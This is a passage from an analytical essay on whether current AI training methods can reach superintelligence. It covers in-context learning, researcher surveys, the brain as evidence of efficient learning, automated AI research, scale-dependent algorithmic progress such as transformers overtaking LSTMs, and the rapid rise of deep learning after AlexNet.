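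The mathematical results are therefore good evidence that the current recipe, including reinforcement learning, doesn't have a low ceiling, but they are weak evidence about imitation alone. They also come from a field where checking an answer is quick and exact. A system that designs drugs or runs a company may wait months for noisy feedback, so success at proofs doesn't show that the same training would work for those tasks. OpenAI also hasn't released the model that wrote its manuscripts, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how closely the model's training resembled the usual stages.

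### What a frozen model can learn

After developers freeze a model's parameters, it can't learn from its work the way a new employee does. Whether overcoming this limitation requires a new algorithm depends on how much a model can learn from the text in its context window.

A small example shows that a frozen network can learn. Suppose developers train a network to predict coin flips. Each training sequence comes from a different coin, and every bias from "never heads" to "always heads" is equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the best possible estimate of the probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). A well-trained network will come close to this formula, giving heads a probability of about 0.5 before the first flip and about 0.75 after eight heads in ten. The network has then learned about a coin that wasn't in its training data, without any change to its parameters.

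Genewein and colleagues use the same idea to argue that the current paradigm could lead to a lot of progress. Their theoretical ideal, AIXI, has two parts. Its predictor combines every computable explanation of its observations, giving simpler ones more weight and updating the weights as evidence arrives. Its planner then picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Recent theoretical work suggests that the predictor could provide most of AIXI's capability. A vast body of text contains traces of a huge number of tasks, and a large enough network that learned to predict all of it would become a rough, computationally feasible approximation of AIXI's predictor. Developers could then add planning.

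On this view, the current paradigm, together with active research areas such as continual learning, might reach superintelligence "without fundamental theoretical blockers". Genewein and colleagues call the arguments for this "neither complete nor conclusive". They also concede that today's models have clear practical problems with continual learning, very long texts and robust planning. An argument about what a network could represent in the limit gives little idea of how much compute and data the network would need to learn it.

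The coin example has limits. During training, the network learned how to learn about coins with a fixed bias. With a coin whose bias reversed every seven flips, it might never detect the pattern, because training never rewarded it for doing so. What it learns about a coin also disappears when the sequence of flips ends. Ten years in a job change a person in ways that would be hard to write down, and a model that had to reread ten years of notes before each task would be slow and expensive even if the notes were good.

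Developers can partly make up for a model's limited memory by letting it store notes and search them later, and by retraining it from time to time on records of its work. LeCun and the defenders of current methods agree that systems need better memory, but they disagree about whether notes and retraining will be enough or the learning algorithm itself has to change.

### What the AAAI survey measured

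The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as a judgement on scaling up large language models, but the question covered current approaches of every kind, which could include systems such as AlphaGo. It was also only about scaling those approaches up, not about whether current models are a dead end, as the headline claimed. A researcher who expects developers to reach AGI by adding continual learning to a transformer could answer "very unlikely" and still expect them to train it with gradient descent.

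The survey had 475 respondents. About 20 per cent were students, 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19 per cent worked in corporate research, the sector that builds the largest models. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 per cent those on embodied AI, so the 76 per cent figure may be based on fewer than 475 people. AAAI published the results in March 2025, before most of the recent gains from reasoning models.

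The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the shortcomings that the report's expert panel identified: current systems plan poorly over long periods, can't learn continuously, and lack the structured memory for past episodes that people have. The panel also saw gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. These criticisms are close to LeCun's.

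Many respondents also thought that AI reasoning lacked symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic. Nearly 62 per cent of those who answered estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. The mathematical results of 2026 show why this prediction is hard to judge. A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean, an entirely symbolic program, checked many of them.

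Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus against the current recipe. They cite no survey, but the AAAI figures fit their claim reasonably well. The consensus is only that something must be added, which could be anything from a better memory to a new theory of learning.

### Learning from few examples

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, is more concerned with how models generalise. He told Patel in a November 2025 interview that they generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and wins contests. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

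By their early teens, children have heard or read something like 100 million words. A model trained on LeCun's 20 trillion tokens learns from around 200,000 times as much language. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the model also learns far more facts than any child, but few people need to read a million examples of anything to become good at it.

One reply is that the child didn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and perhaps pretraining does the same for a language model. After pretraining, a model can often learn a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, which looks more like human learning. The strength of this reply depends on how much evolution could have passed on, a question central to the argument from the brain.

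### The brain as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the brain has and language models lack. About eight billion people share basically one brain design, and someone who wants to become an industrial designer just learns how, without needing a special version of the brain. Byrnes expects future AI to work like this, with one design that can figure out any job. He thinks researchers who study language models underestimate how different such a system would be.

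The size of the genome is one reason to think that the brain's design is fairly simple. Human DNA has about three billion letters, and each can take four values, so the whole genome holds about 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome is too small to specify each one, and it must also encode the rest of the body. It is also far too small to hold the 60 terabytes of text used to train a language model. Evolution may have given people useful tendencies and a good way to learn, but most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

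The other reason is that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has a similar layered structure throughout, although the areas that handle vision, touch and language do very different work. In experiments on newborn ferrets, Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted signals from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally receives signals from the ears. That tissue developed responses to visual patterns. Much of the cortex seems to run a general learning algorithm and become specialised through the signals it receives.

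Both observations support the view that a powerful general learning algorithm exists and that evolution could encode it compactly. They are weaker evidence that language models lack one, because transformers also have a uniform structure and a short description. A transformer repeats the same kind of layer many times, and developers have used it for text, images, computer code and proteins. Its basic design and training procedure would fit in a short guide.

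Other safety researchers have objected that the brain seems much more complex than a language model, even if one counts only the parts that learn from scratch. Byrnes replies that people tend to overstate the brain's complexity. The size of the genome doesn't settle the disagreement. The genome should be compared with the program that trains a model, since both exist before any learning takes place, and not with the trained model's parameters, which are much larger. A basic training program takes up far less than a megabyte, so the genome has room for a learning algorithm hundreds of times longer than the one behind language models, but nobody knows how much of that room the brain uses.

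Evolution provides another argument that the brain's algorithm is complex. It can only keep changes that help an animal almost immediately, so it presumably built the algorithm out of many innovations that were each useful on their own. AI researchers might then copy these one at a time and improve existing systems with each. One answer is that people who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which its inventors developed it. Engineers developed the steam engine in stages from cruder machines that worked, but someone who reproduced a modern one part by part could easily find that it did nothing until the last part was in place. Rat brains may also already contain all the basic ideas, and most of what evolution added on the way to humans may have been a larger brain and the blood supply to support it.

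Byrnes's most specific claim about what language models lack is that they can't learn to predict a remark without becoming more likely to make it. Pretraining on a remark in a certain context makes a model more likely to produce that remark in that context. But if Alice hears Bob say something strange, she may learn to predict that Bob would say it and still think he is talking nonsense. Byrnes suspects that a mechanism that made her repeat Bob's words would hinder her understanding, so he doubts that developers could get a brain-like system to human level sooner by mixing in imitation.

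Byrnes's critics think that developers could combine imitation with almost any kind of reinforcement learning, as DeepMind did when the original AlphaGo started from human games. They also point out that language models learn more from imitation than a collection of things to say. For example, training on miscellaneous software projects makes a model better at programming in all kinds of other settings. The model currently learns less from those projects than a good programmer would, as Byrnes could point out, but this is a difference of degree. Showing that something essential is missing would require measuring how the gap changes with scale.

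The brain proves that learning from far less text than today's models use is possible, and it makes it plausible that a compact algorithm is responsible. But it doesn't show that people will discover this algorithm before developers reach superintelligence with a less efficient one. Byrnes also expects a brain-like system to need little compute and to improve very quickly once it works, but neither follows from the existence of a compact algorithm.

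### When AI systems do the research

Even if current methods are good enough to automate AI research, the automated researchers might find better ones. For years, people have used computers to search for improvements to AI, mostly by tuning settings and trying variations on a network's layout. Two more recent results from Google DeepMind show what such searches can now do.

In reinforcement learning, an update rule determines how a network should change after each batch of experience. People normally design this rule, but in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh, Silver and colleagues used another neural network as the rule. They trained many agents with it on many games, adjusted it so that the agents would earn more reward, and repeated the process. The resulting rule beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari games, and it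 also did well on tests that had not been used to discover it.

AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, searches through programs. A language model proposes changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known general method, from 1969, needed 49. It also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by about one per cent. Gemini models propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so this is a small example of an AI system helping to train its successors.

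Both results look more like refinements than new paradigms. The discovered update rule still trains neural networks by gradient descent, and gradient descent also trained the network that produced the rule. People chose that arrangement and the games used for the search. AlphaEvolve made an existing training procedure run faster without changing the procedure itself. The update rule is more interesting, because a machine designed a part of the learning algorithm that experts had worked on for decades, and did it better than they had.

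Recursive self-improvement could be dramatic and still leave today's learning algorithm in place, because AI systems can improve each other without changing it. Genewein and colleagues compare the possibilities to human evolution. Better code and designs resemble genetic change. Better data resembles culture, as when one generation of models writes proofs, tools and worked examples that the next one learns from. Specialised agents can also divide up their work, as people do in an economy. Only changes to code and designs could replace gradient descent, but large gains are possible without them. AlphaZero went from random play to superhuman strength with a fixed design by learning from data it generated, and people became far more capable over the past few thousand years with little change to their brains.

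How much research AI systems do is therefore poor evidence about whether the learning algorithm will change. Genewein and colleagues note that AI systems already speed up AI research somewhat, for instance by making coding faster. A company could hand nearly all of its coding to AI systems and still have people choose which ideas to test. It could also automate the choice of ideas and get many small variations on the current algorithm but no new one.

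However, small variations can add up. According to Genewein and colleagues, past gains in algorithmic efficiency came largely from many incremental changes, with few breakthroughs like the transformer. A threefold gain each year would multiply efficiency by about 59,000 in a decade. If automated researchers sustained or exceeded that pace, they might replace every part of the current recipe without making any single discovery that would count as a paradigm shift.

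To depart further from today's algorithms, automated researchers would need a good way to judge unfamiliar ideas. Genewein and colleagues think that self-improvement could stall if reliable feedback doesn't grow as fast as the systems' ability to generate proposals. AlphaEvolve could judge its proposals by counting multiplications, and the search for an update rule could use game scores, but nobody has a comparable score for how well an untried learning algorithm would work in a system thousands of times larger. Automated researchers would also have to wait for experiments to finish, and the largest would still be too expensive to run for every idea. If they judged new algorithms by small trials, they could test many more than people can, but they would reject any algorithm that only works well at a large scale.

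## How can a method that looks weak today become the best one at larger scale?

An algorithm can do worse than its rivals in every experiment researchers can afford and still be the best one at a scale nobody has tried. This can happen if its loss starts higher than a rival's but falls faster as compute grows. It is hard to establish whether real algorithms behave this way because the experiments that would settle it are so expensive.

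### Two curves that cross

Researchers usually describe how a method's loss falls with compute by the formula

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b).

Here C is the training compute and E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because the next word isn't always predictable. The other term is the reducible loss. The coefficient a sets its height, and the exponent b sets how fast it falls as compute grows. Ten times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11 per cent if b is 0.05 and by about 17 per cent if b is 0.08.

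Suppose that an old method has the values a₁ and b₁, and a new one has a₂ and b₂. Both learn from the same text, so they share the same E. The new method has the larger coefficient, which makes it worse at small scale, but it also has the larger exponent. The curves cross where the two reducible losses are equal:

a₁·C^(−b₁) = a₂·C^(−b₂), so C* = (a₂/a₁)^(1/(b₂ − b₁)).

The new method has the lower loss only above C*. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.08, C* is the ratio of the coefficients raised to the power of 1/0.03, or about 33, so even a moderately higher coefficient for the new method puts the crossing at a very large amount of compute. If the new method's coefficient is about 4.6 times the old one's, the curves cross at 10²² operations.

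A difference in loss is hard to interpret, so researchers often convert it into compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), such that the new method with compute C/f(C) reaches the same loss as the old method with compute C. Substituting this into the two curves gives a₁·C^(−b₁) = a₂·(C/f)^(−b₂), and solving for f gives

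f(C) = (C/C*)^(1 − b₁/b₂).

In the example, 1 − 0.05/0.08 is 0.375, so f(C) = (C/10²²)^0.375.

| Compute used by the old method | Compute the new method needs to match it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | about 32 times more |
| 10²⁰ | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | about 5.6 times more |
| 10²² | 10²² | the same |
| 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²³ | about 5.6 times less |
| 10²⁶ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | about 32 times less |

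A team that compared the two methods at 10¹⁸ operations would have good reason to drop the new one, but a company still using the old one at 10²⁶ would be using about 32 times more compute than it needed. The differences in loss are much smaller. At equal compute, the new method's reducible loss is about a third higher at 10¹⁸ and about a quarter lower at 10²⁶. Because the curves are so shallow, even a modest reduction in loss takes a lot more compute.

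If the exponents are equal, f is a constant, and one small trial is enough to measure the new method's advantage at every scale. The advantage changes with scale only if the exponents differ, so it matters a great deal whether changing the method ever changes the exponent.

### From LSTMs to transformers

The best-studied case is how the transformer overtook the LSTM (long short-term memory network), previously the standard network for text. An LSTM processes a passage in order and carries forward a running summary, so unlike a transformer, it can't directly access earlier words.

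Gundlach and colleagues came to this case while trying to find out which inventions had cut language models' compute requirements by a factor of about 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. That figure follows from the eight-month halving that Shah and colleagues cite, which comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of 231 published models.

The first experiments were ablations, in which researchers put an older component back into a system and measure how much worse it gets. The test system was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The modern activation function, SwiGLU, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of encoding the position of words reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and normalising the signal before each layer instead of after it reduced it by a factor of 1.87. The choice of learning-rate schedule made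 less than 5 per cent difference.

These savings didn't multiply together. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the improvements at once, the combined factor was 1.33, whereas multiplying the separate measurements gives 3.55. Components that engineers have chosen to work together may do badly beside an older part, so replacing them one at a time exaggerates how much each one matters.

At this scale, the whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer gave a 7.9-fold gain. Adding estimates from other papers for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

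Differences in slope could account for the missing factor, so Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each family and fitted a curve to each. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. It was 0.089 for a transformer built from older components, so nearly all of the change in slope came from the switch of architecture rather than from later refinements.

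The size of the transformer's advantage therefore depends on the scale of training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Extrapolating to the compute that leading developers used in 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a gap of about 77 times.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, which they take as the frontier of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to an early transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Correcting the balance between model size and data cuts it by another factor of 3.7, and the improvements that don't depend on scale cut it by a further 2.6. Together these come to a factor of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit by their logarithms, which gives the two scale-dependent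 changes 88 per cent of the gain. The remaining factor of 6.5 between this total and the 22,000 could come from better data, better tokenisers or many small inventions that nobody tested.

Commentaries often give different numbers because they quote the first version of the paper, from November 2025. For example, a summary by MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where most of the team work, gives the scale-dependent share as 91 per cent and extrapolates to 2025.

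If these results are right, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline used to measure it. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63 per cent in efficiency each year relative to an LSTM, because the gap widens as the models grow, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant at twofold. A forecaster who used the LSTM as a baseline could therefore record rapid algorithmic progress even in years when nobody invented a new algorithm.

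Transformers were already ahead in the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and their lead grew with scale, so the experiments don't quite show a weak method overtaking a strong one. If the two fitted curves are extended downwards, they cross at around 10¹³ operations, at or below the bottom of that range. But a real crossing is plausible, because Ho and colleagues cite earlier work in which LSTMs and convolutional networks were more efficient than transformers at small scale.

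### Problems with a long extrapolation

Every model in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI, whose researchers worked on the 2024 estimate, points out that the LSTMs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. The frontier figure for 2023 is about five orders of magnitude higher. Extrapolating that far turns a small error in slope into a large error in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain across that range.

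Poor tuning could also distort the comparison. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on how to scale LSTMs, so a better way of training LSTMs might narrow the gap. Researchers have since found settings at which plain stochastic gradient descent trains transformers almost as well as the Adam optimiser, though engineers had long believed it was much worse.

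These experiments might also have understated the transformer's lead, because their passages were only 128 tokens long. Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that transformers scale better than LSTMs because they exploit long contexts.

A lower loss is also not the same as greater ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from capability scores, but its main method assumes that a better algorithm adds the same amount of capability at every level of compute. An appendix considers the alternative, that the gain grows with compute, but leaves it for future work. To test it, researchers would have to compare capabilities at very different amounts of compute.

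Epoch AI thinks scale-dependence explains part of the measured progress and better data explains another part. Developers now use heavily processed and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Models have also improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which an advantage that grows only with compute can't explain.

Researchers may also have found scale-dependent methods because they were looking for them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the results of Gundlach and colleagues as conclusive, which seems too strong given the limits above. But it usefully points out that developers were increasing compute throughout this period, so they had good reason to keep methods that benefited from more of it. An AI system that had to improve itself with a fixed amount of compute might concentrate on methods that get more out of small training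 runs.

### Images, model size and experts

Image recognition is a clearer example of one method overtaking another as scale increases. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so its design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a cat looks much the same in any corner. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, treats them like words, and has to learn most of this from examples.

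*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compared transformers with convolutional networks called ResNets. The ResNets were better after pretraining on smaller sets of images, but they stopped improving sooner as the sets grew, and the transformers overtook them. In a comparison of two networks that used similar amounts of computation, the transformer was much worse with 9 million training images and better with 90 million or more. Built-in assumptions seem to help a network when it has few examples, because it doesn't have to learn them from the data, and to matter less, or even hurt, when it has many.

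Vision transformers overtake ResNets as data grows, not just compute, and the crossover point depends on how researchers train the networks. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) used a different optimiser, SAM, which greatly reduced the transformers' disadvantage on small datasets. With SAM, a vision transformer matched a large ResNet after training on only half of ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million images. According to *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), later researchers also improved ResNets with modern training procedures, reaching accuracy similar to the transformers'. Differences in training therefore explain some of the original crossover.

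Methods with fewer assumptions do not always scale better. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), an overview of this research, cites work on neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Building the right physical symmetries into such a network changes its scaling exponents, so an assumption that fits the problem may affect how quickly a method improves with scale as well as how well it performs at small scale.

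The second scale-dependent change in the LSTM study was a new rule for dividing compute between model size and training text, and it involved no new architecture or learning algorithm. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and text should grow at more similar rates. Their rule, called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it, recommends about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. GPT-3 and Google's PaLM were trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

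Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the correction saves. It gives almost no saving at 10¹⁹ operations, so a researcher who tested the older rule at that scale would have found hardly anything to correct. The saving rises to a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² operations and more than 40 at 10²⁵. Ho and colleagues calculated the saving differently and got a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2 and 4 at the scale of PaLM. The two estimates differ at large scale, but both increase with scale.

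Mixtures of experts may be another case, though the figures are less consistent. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain in compute efficiency, a number they take from other papers because such models are hard to test at small scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, cites one paper that estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² operations and another that estimates a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰. In both papers the gain increases with compute, but the larger estimate is for the smaller scale, so they can't both be right about the same kind of model. The growth may also depend on whether developers add more experts as the model gets larger, since the twofold estimate holds the number of experts constant.

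### Data filtering, where the gain shrinks

An improvement can also lose its value at larger scale. Developers normally filter web text to keep only what looks useful. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared filtered and unfiltered samples of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They applied five filters to a pool of about 670 million tokens, and the strictest kept about 2 per cent of it.

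For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filters helped, and further training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, training on the unfiltered pool beat all five filters once the models had gone through the data enough times. As compute increased, training without a filter went from the worst choice to the best. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. Such a document may still contain both "Paris" and "France", from which a model can learn that the two are connected.

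Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger pools and models and extrapolated from the results. They estimate that training on an unfiltered 240-trillion-token pool could become better than filtering it first at around 10³⁰ operations. That is five times the compute of the 2030 training run that Shah and colleagues consider, so the finding is no reason to stop filtering now.

The cause here differs from the one in the worked example. A strict filter leaves less text, so a model with a lot of compute has to train on the same documents many times and learns less each time. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes the same effect in models that match images to text. With little compute, keeping only the top-scoring 10 to 20 per cent of examples worked best, but the advantage shrank quickly as training went on and the examples repeated. A developer with an unlimited supply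 of good new text might never reach the point where a looser filter does better.

### Evidence that the slope rarely changes

Many researchers expect a new architecture to lower the loss curve without changing its slope. Ho and colleagues tested this with their historical data. A statistical model in which progress came only from changes in the exponents, which set the slope, predicted results about as badly as models with no algorithmic progress. In another model, which allowed both changing exponents and efficiency gains that were the same at every scale, most of the progress came from the efficiency gains. They concluded that changing exponents had had a negligible effect.

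They also estimated that the transformer needed less computation than earlier and competing architectures, by a factor of 7.2 at 10²⁵ operations (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7) and 6.6 at 10²². Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of 352 at roughly 10²² operations.

Part of the disagreement comes from the statistical method. For this estimate, Ho and colleagues assumed that a transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same proportion at every scale, so the estimate could hardly show a large change in the gain as scale increased. They also compared transformers with a group that included networks newer than the LSTM. Their data couldn't easily distinguish the two explanations of progress, since a model that allowed both predicted new results about as well as the one they preferred. New algorithms and larger models tended to arrive together, and few people trained very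 large LSTMs. Ho and colleagues warn that their 22,000-fold figure doesn't account for scale-dependence.

Experiments give the sceptics better support, including two that Gundlach and colleagues mention. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found that two kinds of recurrent network improved at the same rate with more data, as did networks trained with two different optimisers. Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between several architectures for translation, including one that mixed LSTM and transformer parts. With the right settings, the newer optimiser Muon is about 1.4 times as compute-efficient as the widely used AdamW, and the gain holds across scales.

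The most recent evidence suggests the opposite, but the effects are small. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) made networks deeper during training. The idea is that a network learns simple patterns first, so a developer can save compute by adding most of the depth later. The researchers worked out separate settings for each architecture at each scale, and they suggest that earlier studies missed such effects by not doing so.

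The growing network needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard transformer with the same performance at 10²⁰ operations, and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹. The projected saving at 10²⁵ is a factor of 2.7. To test the fitted curve, a model with 7.4 billion parameters was trained with eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and its loss was close to the prediction. This model matched a version of GPT-3 with about 20 times less compute, but most of that saving comes from other improvements since 2020, because a well-tuned standard transformer would have needed only 1.8 times as much compute as the growing network.

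Chen and colleagues' gain grows by about 10 to 15 per cent with each tenfold increase in compute. The transformer's lead over the LSTM nearly doubles with the same increase, according to the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. So architectures can change the slope of the scaling curve, but changes as large as that from LSTMs to transformers seem to be rare. *Coupled Scaling* also cites a 2023 comparison of language models in which the ranking of architectures changed with scale, so the sceptics' results don't hold for every set of designs.

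### Improvements that appear only as compute grows

Forethought uses these findings to question a common picture of AI research, in which researchers draw ideas from one pool and each idea saves the same amount of compute whenever they find it. If most important ideas are scale-dependent, there are many pools, and each becomes worth exploring only once experiments are large enough to make the benefits of its ideas obvious. In smaller experiments, those ideas make little difference or do harm. For example, Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer, by 2026 even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so easily that somebody would notice.

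Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers may be one of the methods that look weak at small scale and become strong at larger scale. It can work only if the model sometimes succeeds, and small models almost never solve hard problems. A researcher who tried it on GPT-2 would probably have concluded that it didn't work. This explanation fits what people know about reasoning models. But Forethought admits that nobody has measured how the gain from this training changes with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues did for loss. A clean experiment would be difficult because this training comes after several other stages that also affect the result.

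Forethought thinks this scale-dependence could make a rapid takeoff either less likely or more likely if total compute stopped growing. It implies that past progress at constant compute was slower than the usual estimates suggest, which is a reason to expect less of it in future. But it also makes past progress a poorer guide, since nobody has explored the ideas that today's much larger experiments can test.

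### What a small trial can rule out

A comparison at one scale gives a single value of f, so it can show only that the new method isn't better at that scale. In the worked example, the team testing at 10¹⁸ operations would get the same result whether the new method would be better at 10²² operations or stay 32 times less efficient at every scale.

Trials at several scales can rule out much more, because they measure the slopes. Between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations, the new method's excess in reducible loss would fall from about 51 per cent to 32 per cent, and a careful team should notice the drop. If the excess stayed constant or grew, the team could reject the method with some confidence, provided both curves kept their shape at larger scales.

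Predicting where the curves will cross is much harder. Suppose the team measured the excess at 10¹⁸ operations correctly but made a small error in the slopes. If the true difference between the exponents was 0.04 instead of 0.03, the curves would cross at 10²¹ operations. If it was 0.02, they would cross at 10²⁴, which is a thousand times more compute, even though each value is only 0.01 away from the team's estimate.

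Real scaling curves also sometimes bend late or follow different laws in different ranges, as *Coupled Scaling* notes. If a method does nothing below a certain scale, as may be true of reinforcement learning, a small trial would show no slope to measure. A new method's settings are also usually less well tuned, because few people have worked on it, so a trial may underestimate both its starting point and its slope.

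Success at small scale is an equally uncertain guide to performance at larger scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Chen and colleagues' prediction held when they tested it at eight times the compute of the runs it was based on. But the case that transformers account for most of a decade's algorithmic progress depends on extending the LSTM curve to about a hundred thousand times the scale of the largest LSTM in the experiment.

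## How fast could a marginal method take over, and would anyone see it coming?

Most AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades and then adopted them almost all at once. Language-model pretraining and reinforcement learning for reasoning later went from marginal to central within a few years. Byrnes expects the next change to be faster and much harder to notice. He thinks a method hardly anyone cares about could produce a superintelligence within two years of its first impressive result, or even within a single training run.

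### Image recognition before and after 2012

The ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, gave every team the same labelled photographs and asked for programs that could sort new ones into 1,000 categories. A program made five guesses for each picture and failed if all five were wrong. The best program failed on 28.2 per cent of pictures in 2010 and the best in 2011 failed on 25.8 per cent, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). Nobody entered a deep neural network (one with many layers) in either year. In 2012 one team did, and its network, AlexNet, won by failing on only 16.4 per cent, nearly ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. A year later the vast majority of entries used deep networks, according to the contest's history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

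Most of the method was decades old. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the slopes for gradient descent, dates from either the early 1960s or 1970, depending on the history, and LeCun had used it to train convolutional networks by 1989. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) attributes the long delay largely to hardware. Ordinary processors run instructions mostly in sequence and keep fetching data from memory, while a neural network needs a huge number of simple multiplications that can run in parallel. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed for video games and animation, do this well, and researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

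The data had changed too, since ImageNet dates only from 2009. AlexNet's designers added some new tricks, but compute and data had changed far more than the ideas.

Early signs appeared in smaller contests. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, lists the successes of his own laboratory in Switzerland. Its networks won three handwriting contests in 2009. In 2010 it set a record for reading handwritten digits with little more than backpropagation, distorted copies of the training images and a GPU. In 2011 one of its networks read traffic signs twice as well as people did and six times as well as the best non-neural method. Schmidhuber is openly concerned with who gets the credit, but the organisers kept the test data secret, so the results are hard to dismiss.

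Someone who followed those contests could have had up to three years' warning, but few people seem to have concluded that the method would take over. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes a later remark by LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, that most of the field had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012. Schmidhuber mentions that Apple and DeepMind hired people from his laboratory, but he doesn't say when, so the companies may have been reacting to AlexNet.

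The earlier ImageNet results gave almost no warning of AlexNet. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, by the research group AI Impacts, estimates how many years ahead of the trend AlexNet was. The winning error fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011 and by 9.4 points the next year. That is four years of progress at the old rate, so AlexNet arrived about three years early. It was four years early if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error, and six if measured by the reciprocal. None of these is a huge jump, but the trend consisted of only two results, so nobody could have forecast much from it.

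Deep networks then took about three years to cross the range of human performance on this task. AlexNet was the first entry to beat the beginner level set in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range*. In 2015, a network called ResNet had an error rate of 3.57 per cent, beating a skilled human annotator's 5.1 per cent.

### Language models and reasoning

Training a network to predict before teaching it a task is also an old idea. Schmidhuber's 1991 system was a stack of recurrent networks that each first learned to predict its next input. Hinton and a colleague revived interest in a related kind of pretraining in 2006. Then GPUs made it possible to train deep networks on labelled examples alone, and most of the contest winners after 2009 did not use pretraining. Many people in 2013 must have thought pretraining was becoming obsolete.

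Language modeling came back with the transformer and a lot more text. Byrnes points out that large language models barely existed in 2018 and that GPT-4 came out only five years later, in 2023. The early models were cheap to train. Byrnes's February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, cites an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for about $43,000, using 32 chips for a week. The clearest early sign was the scaling laws published in 2020, which gave readers a reasonable forecast of how far a transformer's loss would keep falling, but not of what a model with that loss could do.

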